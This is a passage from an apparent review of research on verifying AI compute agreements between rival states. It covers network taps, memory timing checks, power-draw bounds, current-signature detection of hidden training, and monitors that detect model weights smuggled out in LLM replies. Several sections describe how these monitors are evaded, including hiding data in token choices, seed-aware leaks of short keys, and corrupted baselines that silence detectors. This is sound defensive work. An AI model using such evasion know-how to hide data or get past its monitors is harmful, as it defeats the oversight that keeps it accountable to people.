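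A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time, the state will use a hidden site, and the system as a whole will catch it only about 20% of the time. Small violations can also add up, for example if a state combines a little unexplained time at known sites with a modest undeclared site. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each question lower than the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

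They propose six largely separate layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could address all four questions. Attestations can be forged, which is a good reason not to rely on the chips alone. Much of the recent work therefore concerns equipment that monitors the chips from outside.

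### A record of everything that crosses the boundary

Spot checks can't find a job that the prover left out of its records. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, can help because it records the traffic of every job, declared or not. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, describes a full design based on such taps. The design is intended for rival states that don't trust each other or each other's chips.

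1. The prover's AI servers sit inside a guarded boundary, and every link to the outside passes through a tap.
2. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover sees the same hashes and keeps the underlying data.
3. The prover writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
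5. Computers in that room compare the data with the hashes, rerun the jobs and check whether the rules permitted them. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room.

The hashes commit the prover to its traffic before it knows what the verifier will choose to check. Ideally, a verifier could recompute all the data that left the servers from the data that entered them, so the design needs reruns that match bit for bit. Any outgoing data that can't be reproduced might contain the results of other work.

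Besides AI requests, the traffic includes administrator logins, file transfers and messages from scheduling software. The draft leaves open how much of this an operator could make reproducible. One commenter objected that exact reproduction would require rebuilding most of the software in a data centre. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, which Cankaya also treats as a separate problem. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

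According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore gives each state its own computers and compares the results, so neither has to trust a chip the other supplied. An optical splitter, little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends both sides the same signal. It has no circuits in which to hide anything, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

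The same principle protects the prover's secrets. The prover recomputes every hash that the verifier's tap sends out, so the tap can't add other data. The auditing room has at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and it releases a result only if all the sets agree. A deliberate disagreement could still reveal one bit of information, so the two sides have to decide in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

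Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the device that would sit on each cable in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device commits to the traffic and removes information that someone could hide in signal timing or in the labels on each data packet. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That would cover only a prototype, which engineers would still have to attack, improve and install in working data centres.

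The boundary also has to be physically secure. Cankaya calls for guards, cameras, random inspections, and sensors for radio signals and sound. The aim is to keep any remaining covert channel below a few kilobits per second, because blocking every channel would be much harder.

### Checking what the memory holds

The taps do not record a job that sends nothing across the boundary. For this case, Cankaya adds optional memory checks, which apply the older ideas of timing and erasure inside the data centre. The verifier asks for a random piece of data that a server should be holding and measures how long the reply takes. A server can read its working memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds even on a very fast network, and reading it from a fast solid-state drive takes several. A late reply therefore suggests that the data were stored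 somewhere else.

To show that a machine holds nothing else, the verifier fills all of the machine's memory with random data and then asks the machine to return random parts of it. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. Filling the drives would take hours. The machines couldn't serve customers in the meantime, so a verifier couldn't do this often.

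The check shows what the memory held at one moment, but not what the machine did earlier. It is still useful because any undeclared job would have to lose its data or move it across the monitored boundary. The verifier also has to make sure that the server isn't fetching its answers from another machine, either by physically disconnecting the server or by timing its replies. However, Cankaya knows of no experiment in which a network probe distinguished one server's working memory from another's.

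### Counting operations with a power meter

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might show how much computing a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how tight a limit it can set. The energy a machine uses is

E = r · C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ covers everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The meter gives only E. The value of r depends on the kind of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls.

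Suppose a machine used 1,000 joules on computing, and each operation used between 1 and 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The machine did between 500 and 1,000 trillion operations. If the prover declared 500 trillion, a verifier with only the meter reading can't rule out another 500 trillion. If the verifier could establish that each operation used between 1.9 and 2 picojoules, the maximum number of undeclared operations would fall to about 26 trillion.

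Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity here means capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic, and the chip does some other kinds faster. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but they also found that a prover could actually hide at least 41%. When the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement also restricted the prover in other ways, the limit fell to 5.9%, which would still be equivalent to 590 chips at a site with 10,000.

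These limits assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran. A power meter therefore works best alongside reruns, which can check the declared work and narrow the range of r.

A more detailed recording of the current can also help identify the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current during permitted work, which was answering requests and idling. Software given no examples of training then flagged any current that differed from that recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

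One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single GPU. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need to combine evidence before sending anyone to investigate. Kimpson's tests also used a small model, and the simulated operator didn't adapt to the detector.

The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording often caused constant alarms, which the verifier would notice, but some faulty or corrupted recordings made the monitor miss training without warning. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training. A working monitor flagged all of it, while one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%. But this test didn't expose every corrupted recording, so the verifier also has to supervise how the recording is made.

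Cankaya's draft would combine such evidence in a simulation of the prover's hardware. The verifier would calculate how busy the chips and memory should have been and compare this with the amount of work they delivered. The draft gives few details because the research behind it is unpublished. Baker and colleagues expect that accurate accounting may require a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean manufacturing millions of them.

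### Information carried in ordinary replies

A commercial AI service has to send out replies, so a verifier can't block them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how much extra information the replies could carry. They were concerned about an attacker who takes over a server and hides the model's weights in normal-looking replies, but replies could also carry the results of undeclared work.

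The defence uses the shared seed from Token-DiFR, which leaves almost no freedom in the choice of each token. A separate trusted server recomputes some of the replies and looks for tokens that rounding differences alone are unlikely to explain. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the information an attacker could send out undetected to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise send. A model theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days with this defence, and by then the model might have lost much of its value.

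Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned this into a monitor that can run indefinitely. Repeating an ordinary test would let false alarms accumulate, so their monitor instead keeps a running score, which works like a gambler's winnings. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A mismatch then multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean reply halves it. For an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If half the replies contain mismatches, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 replies.

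The monitor raises an alarm at 200. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 200, however long the game lasts. After allowing for possible error in estimating q, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues limit the chance of ever accusing an honest server to 1%. That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q.

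They tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each of four models. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. The detector from Rinberg and colleagues missed all of these attacks and flagged nearly every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many replies, so the follow-up supplied a simple rule.

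Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed all of them at every rate tested, up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker would need about 16 trillion tokens to leak 30 billion 16-bit weights, but fewer than 9,000 to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The monitor can therefore slow the theft of a whole model and still fail to protect a short secret.

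### Sites that nobody declared

Taps, meters and memory checks work only where someone has installed them. A commenter pointed out that Cankaya's design fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem, but said it was outside the scope of the draft and that its solutions are more political than technical.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory and follow them to their destinations. Searching for large buildings is also becoming less reliable, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. Chips sold before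 such a system began would be harder to trace.

Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project of that size would involve many people who could report it, and building a hidden data centre would involve still more. But a government could limit the work to a small, carefully vetted group, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of people needed.

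### How soon could states use these methods?

Three broad assessments give different impressions of how close verification is:

| Assessment | Available at the time | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Most methods need years of research. One secure processor that attaches to existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years |
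| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation | States could probably evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | States couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute | Verification looks possible after five years of serious effort. Some external devices might take only several months, but new security features in chips would take several years |

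The estimates of several months and several years are compatible, because building a device is much quicker than deploying a system that a rival state can't defeat. Cankaya's draft sets even more ambitious targets, calling for equipment that states could deploy within weeks or months and that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

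Replacing chips would cost far more than adding equipment around them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is one reason all three assessments discuss devices that can be added to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues disagree more with Harack and colleagues about human sources. Baker's team counts whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, though of uncertain reliability. Harack's team thinks such evidence is less suitable as the main support for an agreement, but useful alongside technical checks. Since the technical checks aren't ready, an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on human sources and inspections anyway.

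Inspections are politically risky because the access that reveals a violation can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. For AI, they propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where computers could examine sensitive records without showing them to anyone. Cankaya would instead keep the records in the prover's facilities, which avoids moving secrets but creates more auditing rooms to protect.

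### Error or violation?

Even a good detector may not show why something went wrong. If a rerun doesn't match the record, the prover may have hidden some work, but a cosmic ray could also have flipped a bit, or the verifier's software could have produced an error. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

An ambiguous mismatch weakens deterrence because a covert adversary fears exposure, and such a mismatch may not expose anything. A state that expects to be able to blame a malfunction has less reason to obey the rules. But if the verifier treats every fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. A system that makes 3,000 checks a day, with one in 10,000 failing for innocent reasons, would produce an innocent mismatch about every three days.

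Cankaya suggests that the two sides test the system together before relying on it, to learn which faults are common and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues list steps, starting with a request for clarification. The verifier could then open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in one area, ask for a temporary shutdown of the machines concerned, or impose a partial penalty.

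A commenter on Cankaya's draft doubted that any such procedure could make up for a poor detector. The design would use AI systems to judge whether a job served a forbidden purpose, which would probably raise many false alarms. After dismissing hundreds of them, a verifier might dismiss a real violation too. This is a strong objection to checks on a job's purpose, which involve judgement, but a weaker one to checks on whether a particular model ran, because a rerun either matches or doesn't.

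The verifier may also have to work out who was responsible. A cloud company's customer could break the rules without the company knowing, or a company could break them without its government knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their machines or in their territory. If they failed to report a violation they could reasonably have detected, that would count as evidence that they were involved.

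An agreement can avoid some arguments about motive by requiring cooperation. In Cankaya's design, a prover that can't produce data matching a committed hash fails the check. Baker and colleagues similarly propose treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure. The verifier might never learn what the missing data contained, but it wouldn't have to prove that the data recorded a forbidden computation.
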